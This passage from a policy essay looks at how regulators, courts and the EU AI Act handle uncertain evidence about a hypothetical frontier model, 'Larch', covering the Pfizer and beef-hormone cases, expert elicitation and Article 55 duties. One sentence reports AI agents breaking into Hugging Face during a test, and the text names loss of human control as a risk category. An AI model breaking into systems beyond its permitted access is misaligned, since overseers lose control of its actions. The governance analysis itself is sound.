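Larch's regulator could learn from a good safety case how much doubt remains about the model, but somebody would still have to judge whether that much doubt is acceptable. Courts have spent decades working out how freely experts and officials may make such judgements and what they owe the public in return.

### Value judgements inside the evidence

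In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't leave all these judgements to officials. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

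Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities, and others can decide what to do about them. Under the threshold formula, experts likewise estimate *p*, and officials judge *B* and *H*. Rudner had anticipated this reply. An expert who reports 5 percent has accepted that 5 percent is the right figure, on evidence that might also support 2 or 10. Giving a range helps, but the expert must still decide how wide to make it.

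Heather Douglas showed in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) that values enter even earlier, when researchers describe what they have seen. In one of her cases, pathologists in 1978, 1980 and 1990 examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer dangers.

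Larch's testers have the same problem. Suppose they collect 200 answers about viruses, of which 20 would clearly help someone build a weapon and 30 are borderline because they contain an error that a beginner might or might not notice. The share of dangerous answers is 10 percent if the graders exclude the borderline ones and 25 percent if they include them. If the company's capability threshold is 20 percent, the graders' choice decides whether Larch crosses it before any official sees the result.

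This doesn't entitle graders to pick the result they want. Douglas later distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence to demand and using them in place of evidence. A grader may count borderline answers as dangerous because missing a dangerous one could be disastrous, but not because the grader wants Larch banned. These motives are easier to tell apart if the grader has to announce the rule for borderline answers before reading the answers.

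### Assessing risk and managing it

Most regulators divide the work between scientists, who assess the risk, and officials, who decide what to do about it. The US National Research Council gave the division its standard form in 1983, in a report known as the Red Book. Scientists identify the hazard, estimate how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much people are exposed, and combine the results into a description of the risk. Officials then choose a response, considering costs, the law and public opinion. The division makes it harder for officials to distort the science to suit a decision, and for scientists to present their preferences as findings.

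The Red Book acknowledged that assessors have to make assumptions where the science is inconclusive, for example about whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats will do so in people. It recommended written guidelines on which assumption to use when the evidence supports several. Officials can debate such guidelines openly, and every company then gets the same treatment. A guideline for AI tests could specify how graders must treat borderline answers.

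The division can fail if scientists use the same word to estimate a risk and to judge whether it is acceptable. In 1989 a British working party on BSE, or "mad cow disease", called the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. An official inquiry later found that the working party's provisional opinion had been treated for years as a scientific certainty. If the working party had given a rough probability, ministers would have had to decide for themselves whether it was low enough.

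Some questions can be asked of science, but no assessor can use science to answer them. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg called these "trans-science". He calculated that directly detecting the genetic effect of a very low dose of radiation would take about 8 billion mice. Ruling out a one-in-a-million success rate among Larch's beginners presents the same difficulty.

In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio cites Weinberg in arguing that AI needs wider review than technical experts can provide. She draws on a school of thought that recommends "extended peer communities", which bring other affected people into the assessment. Such communities could improve decisions about which harms to look for and who bears them, but would be less help in judging whether a set of laboratory instructions works.

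### The ban on virginiamycin

European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster and eat less. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer Animal Health produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a group of drugs that doctors can use against infections in people. Some scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the whole group and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans.

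Denmark banned virginiamycin in animal feed on the advice of its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but it expected that this could change. The European Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which found in July 1998 that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee added that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people.

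A week later Denmark submitted a study of live rats that offered new evidence of such a transfer. The committee said only that the study contained nothing new. In December the Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

The committee and the Council agreed that important figures were missing, but the committee saw this as a reason to leave the product on sale and the Council as a reason to withdraw it. As Rudner would have expected, they disagreed about how much evidence is enough.

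Pfizer asked the EU's courts to annul the ban. In June 1999 a judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The Court of First Instance then dismissed the company's claim in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

Pfizer had accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk", and the Court agreed that a regulator may not do that. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Court held that a preventive measure can't rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. But the Council did not have to prove that the danger was real or how serious it would be. It needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to conclude that the risk exceeded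 the level it considered acceptable for society.

Pfizer also argued that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace streptogramins, and that resistant bacteria threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The Court replied that the Council had to consider the whole Union, that resistance is virtually irreversible, and that doctors need a choice of antibiotics. It also considered protecting especially vulnerable patients a legitimate aim. The Council did not have to wait for more research, because a precaution taken only after the harm occurs cannot prevent it.

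### Departing from expert advice

The scientific committee's opinion did not bind the Council. According to Segnana, the Court said that scientists have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and that scientific legitimacy is not enough to justify exercising public power. Weimer and Pisani read this as leaving room for political discretion within legal limits.

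The Court set those limits mainly by requiring authorities to give reasons. An authority that rejects its experts' opinion must say specifically why, and its reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. According to the Court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the authority must also examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the experts' reasoning. The Council met this test partly because it drew its different conclusion from the committee's own analysis.

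The Court was more lenient about the rat study. It found that the committee's brief dismissal of the study was not a proper scientific opinion, because it gave no reasons. A second committee had discussed the study, but that committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. So the Council had no adequate expert opinion on an important piece of evidence. The Court excused this as exceptional, saying that the Council already knew enough to take the study into account.

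The Court went further in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The scientific committee had never given an opinion on that product, but the Court let the Council rely on evidence about similar antibiotics. By analogy, a regulator could restrict Larch because of tests on another model, provided it explained why both models have the dangerous ability.

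In *Pfizer*, the Court examined three studies linking virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans, so Mondaq's hostile commentary, *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse*, exaggerates when it concludes from the case that politicians may make policy without regard for scientific facts. A better criticism is that judges don't always enforce the conditions, and a duty to give reasons does little to constrain officials if judges don't read the reasons closely. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* complains that in *Gowan*, a later pesticide case, the Court of Justice glanced at a mixture of evidence without checking whether the Commission had followed the proper steps.

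If an expert committee found "no immediate risk" from Larch, a regulator following *Pfizer* could still hold the model back, but not simply because the public was worried. It could point to the answers about viruses and explain why four days of testing don't justify the committee's confidence.

### How far judges may second-guess a risk assessment

The WTO's Appellate Body took up a similar question in *Continued Suspension* (2008), which followed the dispute over hormone-treated beef. After losing the first case, the European Union obtained 17 new studies and three opinions from a scientific committee. It said its revised ban met WTO rules and that the United States and Canada should drop their retaliatory duties on European goods. A panel consulted several scientists and decided that the Union's risk assessment was inadequate.

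The Appellate Body rejected the panel's method. The panel had surveyed its experts on such questions as whether the hormone oestradiol damages genes, and had followed the majority or whichever opinion seemed most specific and best supported. But neither the panel nor its experts were supposed to judge whether the Union's assessment was correct. The panel should have taken these steps:

1. Identify the scientific basis on which the government relied.
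2. Check that it came from a respected and qualified source.
3. Check that the government's reasoning from the evidence was objective and coherent.
4. Ask whether the conclusions sufficiently justified the measure.

An expert can disagree with a government's conclusion and still confirm that respectable evidence supports it. Dr Guttenplan, one of the panel's experts, considered the evidence of actual harm weak but thought the Union had thoroughly identified the potential for harm. The panel summarised his answer without explaining why it did not help the Union.

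Two other experts, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, had a conflict of interest. They had held senior roles in an international committee's evaluations of the same hormones. The Union had criticised those evaluations in its own assessment, and the panel asked the two experts to evaluate that criticism. Without questioning their competence, the Appellate Body said that people naturally identify with conclusions they helped to reach, and that consulting these two had denied the Union a fair process.

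The United States and Canada objected to this finding, according to WTO (2008). They had a practical point, because good experts are scarce. The panel had found only six available people with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. A workable compromise would let such experts explain their earlier work and answer questions about it, while others judge criticism of it.

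The Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against the ban but did not decide whether the ban was lawful. In *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, Cho (2009) cites his earlier argument that WTO adjudicators should enforce procedural duties and stay out of the substance of risk science. The Appellate Body's test only partly follows this approach, since judges can't tell whether reasoning is coherent without engaging with the science. The test still leaves regulators a lot of freedom. Two of Larch's experts hold opposite views, and if each has respectable evidence, the same judge might have to uphold either a restriction or a release.

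### American courts at the frontiers of science

American judges give agencies similar freedom. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent store existed. The US Supreme Court unanimously accepted the assumption in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when reviewing predictions that an agency makes within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

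The agency had earned some of that deference by disclosing the uncertainty and offsetting the optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones. One of these was that all the volatile material in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the store. Eighteen days later, in *State Farm*, the Court ruled against the road safety agency for dropping a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without even considering a requirement for airbags alone. Courts defer to a difficult prediction that an agency explains, but the agency must still consider obvious alternatives.

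In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. A statute can also deliberately leave a choice to the agency, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

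Courts can still defer to agencies on facts and policy after *Loper Bright*. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, a law review article, notes that appeals to agency expertise sometimes refer to policy choices and sometimes, as in *Baltimore Gas*, to scientific competence. Deference to scientific competence has lost little force. In *Seven County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court cited *Baltimore Gas* and again told judges to defer to agencies' scientific predictions.

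Suppose an American statute let a regulator restrict any model that poses a serious danger. If Larch's developer sued over a restriction, a judge would decide without deference whether the statute covers harm that criminals do with a model's help, but would defer to a reasoned estimate of how much Larch helps them. A company would therefore do better to challenge the regulator's reading of the law than its assessment of the biology. This strategy worked in the benzene case, long before *Loper Bright*.

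### Two models of good administration

The legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher argues in *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism* (2007) that disputes that seem to be between science and democracy are often about what good public administration is. In her rational-instrumental model, officials carry out the legislature's instructions, and fixed methods keep their own opinions out of the decision. In her deliberative-constitutive model, the legislature gives officials a problem that nobody can define fully in advance, and they need discretion to work out a response.

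| | Rational-instrumental | Deliberative-constitutive |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on discretion | A prescribed method, such as quantitative risk assessment | A duty to deliberate properly and give reasons |
| Useful knowledge | Measurements and models | Several disciplines, and the experience of affected people |
| What a judge checks | Whether the method supports the decision | Whether officials considered the relevant facts and arguments |
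| Characteristic failure | False precision, or no action until someone has a number | Arbitrary decisions, or capture by the best-informed participants |

The benzene ruling is closer to the first model, and *Pfizer* to the second. After the benzene ruling, the agency took seven years to adopt a new limit backed by the kind of assessment the Court wanted. The lenient treatment of the rat study in *Pfizer* shows how a system of the second kind can become lax.

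In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) objects that the Act defines risk by probability and severity, as if people could foresee the harms of frontier models and assign probabilities to them. She wants provisional categories that regulators regularly revise. Her warning is sound where nobody has a reliable probability, but the Act's definition doesn't force regulators to invent one. An assessor can describe a risk in words and say how uncertain it is.

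Amodio worries more about the technical standards that companies will use to comply with the Act. The people who write these seemingly neutral standards decide which harms count, and industry has a strong influence on them. Deliberation might not solve this, because developers also know the most about their own models.

Larch's regulator could use both approaches. Fixed scoring rules make sense for the network tests, where evaluators have repeated the same tasks on many models. Nobody has a method for assessing thousands of cooperating copies, so the regulator would have to deliberate on that question and explain its conclusion.

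### Structured expert judgement

When no test can answer a question, a regulator has to ask experts. Structured expert judgement is a more careful way to do this than inviting a few of them to a meeting. An organiser puts precisely worded questions to each expert separately and asks for numbers with ranges. For example, the organiser might ask "Of 100 biology students with Larch's help, how many would complete this laboratory step within a month?" rather than "Is Larch dangerous?", which is too vague for a trial to check.

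The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that also tests the experts. Each of them answers some seed questions, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true value has a 5 percent chance of lying below the low figure, 45 percent of lying between the low and the middle, 45 percent between the middle and the high, and 5 percent above the high. Let *pᵢ* be these expected shares, *sᵢ* the shares in which the true values actually fall, and *n* the number of seed questions. The mismatch is

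*D* = 2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. In the table, three experts each answer 20 seed questions. The true values outside an expert's ranges fall equally above and below them, and the rest fall equally above and below the expert's middle figures.

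| True values outside the expert's range | *D* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ones and uses the product as the expert's weight. In comparisons using past studies, these weights have usually performed better than a simple average, though by less on questions that the organisers did not use to set the weights.

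The regulator could use such weights to settle the earlier disagreement between the expert who put the probability of danger at 0.5 percent and the one who put it at 5 percent. With equal weights, the average would exceed the 1 percent threshold and the regulator would withhold Larch. Suppose the less worried expert missed 2 seed questions and the more worried one missed 6, with equally narrow ranges. The weighted average would then be about 0.93 percent, and the regulator would release the model. If the two experts' scores were swapped, the average would be about 4.6 percent.

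Four extra misses on 20 questions would have reversed the decision, which makes it too dependent on a short quiz. Seed questions also have to resemble the real question. Experts could predict how long a team will need to get past a filter, or how many beginners will complete a step in a current trial, and the organiser would have answers within months. But an expert who predicts such common events well may have no special knowledge of rare catastrophes. The scores are more useful for identifying overconfident experts than for choosing between two estimates so close to a threshold.

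A weighted average can also hide a disagreement that the regulator needs to know about. Discussion helps when experts have misunderstood the question or missed a study, but it can push them towards the most senior person's view. An organiser can let experts discuss their first estimates, have them revise those estimates privately, and publish any dissent with its reasons. The committee that judged the beef hormones allowed minority reports, but Dr Boobis said it had agreed unanimously on every question since at least 1997. Because WTO law lets a government rely on a respected minority opinion, a committee that records only its consensus can deprive a government of useful evidence.

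### The EU's experts and evaluators

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can also alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Act requires members to have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly.

The panel's sixty members can cover many subjects, but they advise and do not run a testing laboratory. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit divided its staff equally between weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, nine people would cover each danger for every frontier model on the European market. They could check a company's tests and repeat a few, but they could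 hardly run a trial with several hundred beginners for each new model. The unit will therefore often depend on the developer's evidence or on outside contractors.

Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Stan reports that since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models. But the developer knows which versions exist, which tools each can use and what its own testers found. An evaluator who gets the public version of Larch, with its filter on, can test the filter but learns little about what the model could do without it. Relying on the developer's cooperation can also give it control over what is published, as when OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. A regulator's evaluators should be able to publish an unwelcome finding without the company's permission.

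Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because so many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, receive research money or free computing from one, or hope to be hired by one. A panel that excluded all of them would know little about how companies train models. Excluding only current employees would be too lenient, since someone who expects a job offer from a developer also has a reason to judge it favorably.

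*Continued Suspension* offers the more precise rule of looking at the expert's connection to the question. A former employee of Larch's developer might fairly judge a rival's network tests, but should not judge a biology test that she designed. The rule also covers people without a financial interest. A researcher who argued in her best-known paper that language models can't help make weapons has a position to defend, as does one who has campaigned for a ban.

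### What a reviewable decision would contain

Judges will rarely know whether Larch is too dangerous. They can check how the regulator reached its answer if the file contains:

- the questions and grading rules, dated before the tests
- the version of the model that testers used, its tools, and any access the company refused
- each expert's estimate, reasons and interests, including those of dissenters
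- the level of risk the regulator considers acceptable, and who set it
- the reasons for departing from any expert advice, at the scientific level *Pfizer* requires
- the date or test result that will reopen the decision

A judge could see from such a file that the graders changed how they treated borderline answers after reading them, or that the regulator ignored the third expert's complaint about the four-day test. The judge would not need to decide which expert is right about viruses.

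Some of the file would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of Larch's best answers could help someone make a weapon. The regulator could publish its reasoning and show the dangerous details only to the judge and to independent experts with security clearance. It could also keep the file short, since it has three weeks and, under *Pfizer*, how thorough the assessment must be depends on how urgent the case is. A regulator who must answer every conceivable objection in writing may put off decisions, as critics of American agencies have long complained.

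The regulator's written record matters as much for an approval as for a refusal. A company that can't sell its model has a reason to sue and can show its losses. People who might die in an attack years later are unlikely to know they are at risk, and a court may refuse to hear them because their injury is too speculative. If only refusals reach court, a cautious lawyer will advise the regulator to approve. The law could reduce that pressure by requiring the regulator to justify approvals as fully as refusals and by giving an independent public body the right to challenge them.

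## The European Union's test for the most capable models

The European Union already requires developers to produce much of the documentation that a judge would need. Under the AI Act and its code of practice, the developer of a highly capable model assesses the danger, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends its reasons to the AI Office. The developer does not have to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

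### Which models the rules cover

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition that accompanies *Article 55* requires this risk to be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread widely through products other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

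A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is hard to measure directly, so the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has them. The company must notify the Commission of such a model, but may argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative (Carey, *Regulating Uncertainty*, 2025).

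The threshold measures how much computing a company used, not how dangerous the model is. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding capability tests.

A developer still has these duties if it publishes its model under an open licence, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2, 2025 comply. Larch is new and close to the highest level of capability, so the rules almost certainly cover it now.

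### What Article 55 demands

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

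Developers must assess a risk even when there is little evidence for it. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55* covers "possible" risks that "may stem" from a model's development, release or use. Larch's developer therefore can't skip the biology assessment just because nobody has shown any danger. The duty also covers risks from development, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a release.

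Article 55 does not define an acceptable level of risk or require the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 9 requires acceptable remaining risk for high-risk systems, but for the most capable models that requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

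A company that doesn't sign the code of practice still has the same legal duties. Unless it complies with a European harmonised standard, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. This means it has to design its own method and persuade officials that the method is good enough.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The code's third chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, first requires a written framework. In it, the company states in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will need at each level of danger. It also forecasts when its models will reach the next level. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release, so if Larch's developer doesn't have one, it has one week left to write it.

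The company then identifies the risks. It must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as dangers to privacy or infrastructure, and write scenarios for how each harm could happen. The possible sources of risk listed in the chapter include many copies of a model running in parallel and interactions with other AI models. Larch's developer must therefore consider cooperating copies even though nobody has a test for them.

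Next, the company gathers evidence on each risk from tests, incident records and experts. Four requirements for the tests would cause trouble for Larch:

- Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it.
- They must test the model with the kinds of tools that customers will use. The network tests, which came before Larch had web access, do not meet this requirement.
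- They need enough time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and the biology test took four days. A full test would take four weeks, and the release is three weeks away.
- Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. A company that found nobody must count the missing test as additional uncertainty.

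The beginners' trial is a "human uplift study", which the chapter gives as an example of a suitable method but does not require. The tests must still be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could ask why the company left the trial out. A recital lets a company use less advanced methods only if those methods can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk, which no four-day test could do.

Under Measure 3.4, the company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It may use numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or words such as "moderate" and "critical". Words are useful when nobody has a reliable probability, but they can also hide an important disagreement. For example, Larch's experts put the probability of danger at 0.5 percent and 5 percent, and an assessor could call both "unlikely".

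### Tiers and the safety margin

The company compares its evidence with "systemic risk tiers" that it has set itself. Under Measure 4.1, it must define these tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so the company has to decide what would worry it next before it builds a model that reaches that level. The company must use tiers for the four listed risks, but it may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

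The code therefore relies on capability thresholds and makes risk thresholds optional, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended. The company must also explain how its criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, but the chapter gives no method for adding the risks up.

Before it concludes that a risk is acceptable, the company must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

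- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out an ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

Suppose Larch scores 45 on a biology test, and the tier that requires stronger safeguards begins at 60. The company thinks that new tools could add up to 8 points after release, and that its short test could have missed up to 10. Adding both to the score gives 63, so the company should treat Larch as having reached the tier. But the company could instead treat the two figures as independent errors and combine them with the usual statistical formula:

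√(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8

Larch's adjusted score is then 57.8, which is still below the tier. The chapter requires a margin "appropriate" for the risk but does not specify its size or how to calculate it. Simple addition is better here because the two errors are probably related. Testers who misunderstand what Larch can do will also be bad at predicting how much new tools will help it.

Uncertainty about safeguards matters most once a model has reached a tier. If Larch's filter stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in testing, but new tricks could reduce that to 90, the company should plan for ten times as many getting through.

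### The decision and the reasons for it

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing a model, using it or releasing it to the public only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. These include withholding or restricting the model as necessary, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

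Inconclusive evidence about a model's safety should therefore keep it off the market, as it would a drug under American law. But AI developers decide for themselves whether their evidence is sufficient, a decision the FDA makes for drugs.

The company has to explain its judgement in a report to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires three things:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
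- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, including any influence from outsiders

The first item resembles a safety case. The second is probably the most useful, because it makes the company state in advance what would prove it wrong. Larch's developer might write that its justification fails if somebody publishes a reliable way around the biology filter. If that happened, the company would have to update the report within a reasonable time. If the company plans a material change to the model, such as a new set of tools, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change to customers.

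The developer sends its report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days later if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version with the main justification. A European AI developer can send its report and release its model on the same day, without waiting for a finding as an American chemical company must.

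Larch's developer could not honestly justify a full public release on its current evidence. It could plan to release the model with biology answers switched off, or only to vetted users, which the chapter lists among possible safeguards. Even then, it would probably miss its release date, because it would first have to repeat the network tests with web access and find out whether the filter withstands determined attackers.

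### The recital on precaution

One recital of the safety chapter recognises the precautionary principle as important, particularly where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Its one practical conclusion is that companies should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Larch's developer should therefore consider what happens when thousands of copies work together for weeks, even if nobody has yet seen this cause harm.

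The recital applies under conditions similar to those in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, but Article 5.7 allows a provisional ban, while the recital only adds risks to the list that a company must examine. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before the company holds a model back. The safety margin and the rule against proceeding make the code far more precautionary than the recital does. The recital could still help an official interpret an ambiguous commitment, because the signatories agree to read the chapter in light of its purpose.

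### Similarly safe or safer models

A company can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption applies separately to each risk. Where it applies, the company need not hire outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company may also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

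The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have gone on the market before the code's publication. The company must know its design and safeguards well, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
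3. The company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

The exemption resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices and shares some of its weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the code's assessment, and the code allows minor increases in risk, which could add up over a series of comparisons.

The code's version is stricter in two ways. A noticeably more capable model cannot qualify, whereas a 510(k) device with different technology can. If a company skipped parts of a model's assessment, that model has arguably not been assessed in full, so a strict official could refuse to accept it as the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, a company relying on it has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

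Larch answers questions about viruses better than its predecessor, so it fails the second condition for biology. If it is also more capable in general, which is likely for a new frontier model, it fails the condition for every other risk too. The exemption mainly helps companies whose models are less capable than ones they have already assessed.

### The Commission's powers

If the AI Office doubts a company's judgement, it has several powers, which differ in the evidence they require. The wording below is from Articles 90 to 93 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition.

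| Step | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Alert by the expert panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information already gathered is "insufficient", or the aim is "to investigate systemic risks" |
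| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | The evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |

The panel can issue an alert without much certainty, but it must identify a specific danger. Larch's answers about viruses would probably qualify, whereas a general fear of what thousands of copies might do together would not, because nobody can yet say concretely what the risk is. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, at least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert. A lone dissenter with a good argument therefore cannot raise one, although WTO law would let a government act on that dissenter's opinion. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but does not require it to.

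The Commission can request information without any suspicion. It can evaluate a model only if there is a gap in what the company has supplied or a systemic risk to investigate, and the AI Office must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how companies must provide that access. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Companies don't have to wait for the Commission before releasing a model, so it would have to choose which models to evaluate beforehand.

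Article 93 oddly applies its strictest evidential test to mitigation, such as a better filter, while the much harsher step of a recall has only to meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". An EU court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU measures must be proportionate and *Pfizer* requires a scientific basis for precaution. But the Act does not require the Commission to finish an evaluation before it restricts a model, so officials could act quickly in an emergency.

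The other oddity is that Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but does not mention Article 55. If Larch's developer refused to test biology properly, the Commission could not use this power to make it run the test. The Commission would have to do its own evaluation of Larch, restrict the model or fine the developer.

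A company that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

### What each side must show

The burden of proof shifts from the company to the Commission when the company releases its model. Before release, the code requires the company to find the risks acceptable, with a margin for error, or hold the model back. After release, the Commission can order mitigation only if it has "serious and substantiated concern", which requires less than proof of danger but more than a lack of proof that the model is safe.

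Suppose Larch's experts never resolve their disagreement. The company should not release the model on such evidence, but it has a commercial reason to side with the least worried expert and declare the risk acceptable. If the Commission's evaluators then test Larch and also get an unclear result, officials may struggle to call their concern "substantiated", so evidence that should have stopped the release may be too weak to justify an order afterwards.

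Officials can more easily argue that the company did its assessment badly, because they don't then have to prove that Larch is dangerous. They can show from the documents that the company spent four days on biology when the code suggests 20. But the code is voluntary, so breaching it does not automatically breach the Act. The Commission would have to show that the company failed to meet Article 55, and how far its assessment fell short of accepted practice would be good evidence of that.

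A fine for that failure would not take Larch off the market. *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

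Press reports sometimes give other figures because the Act has several scales of fines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a maximum of 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems. A developer that misleads the Commission about a general-purpose model or refuses access for an evaluation faces the 3 percent maximum.

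### Enforcement since August 2026

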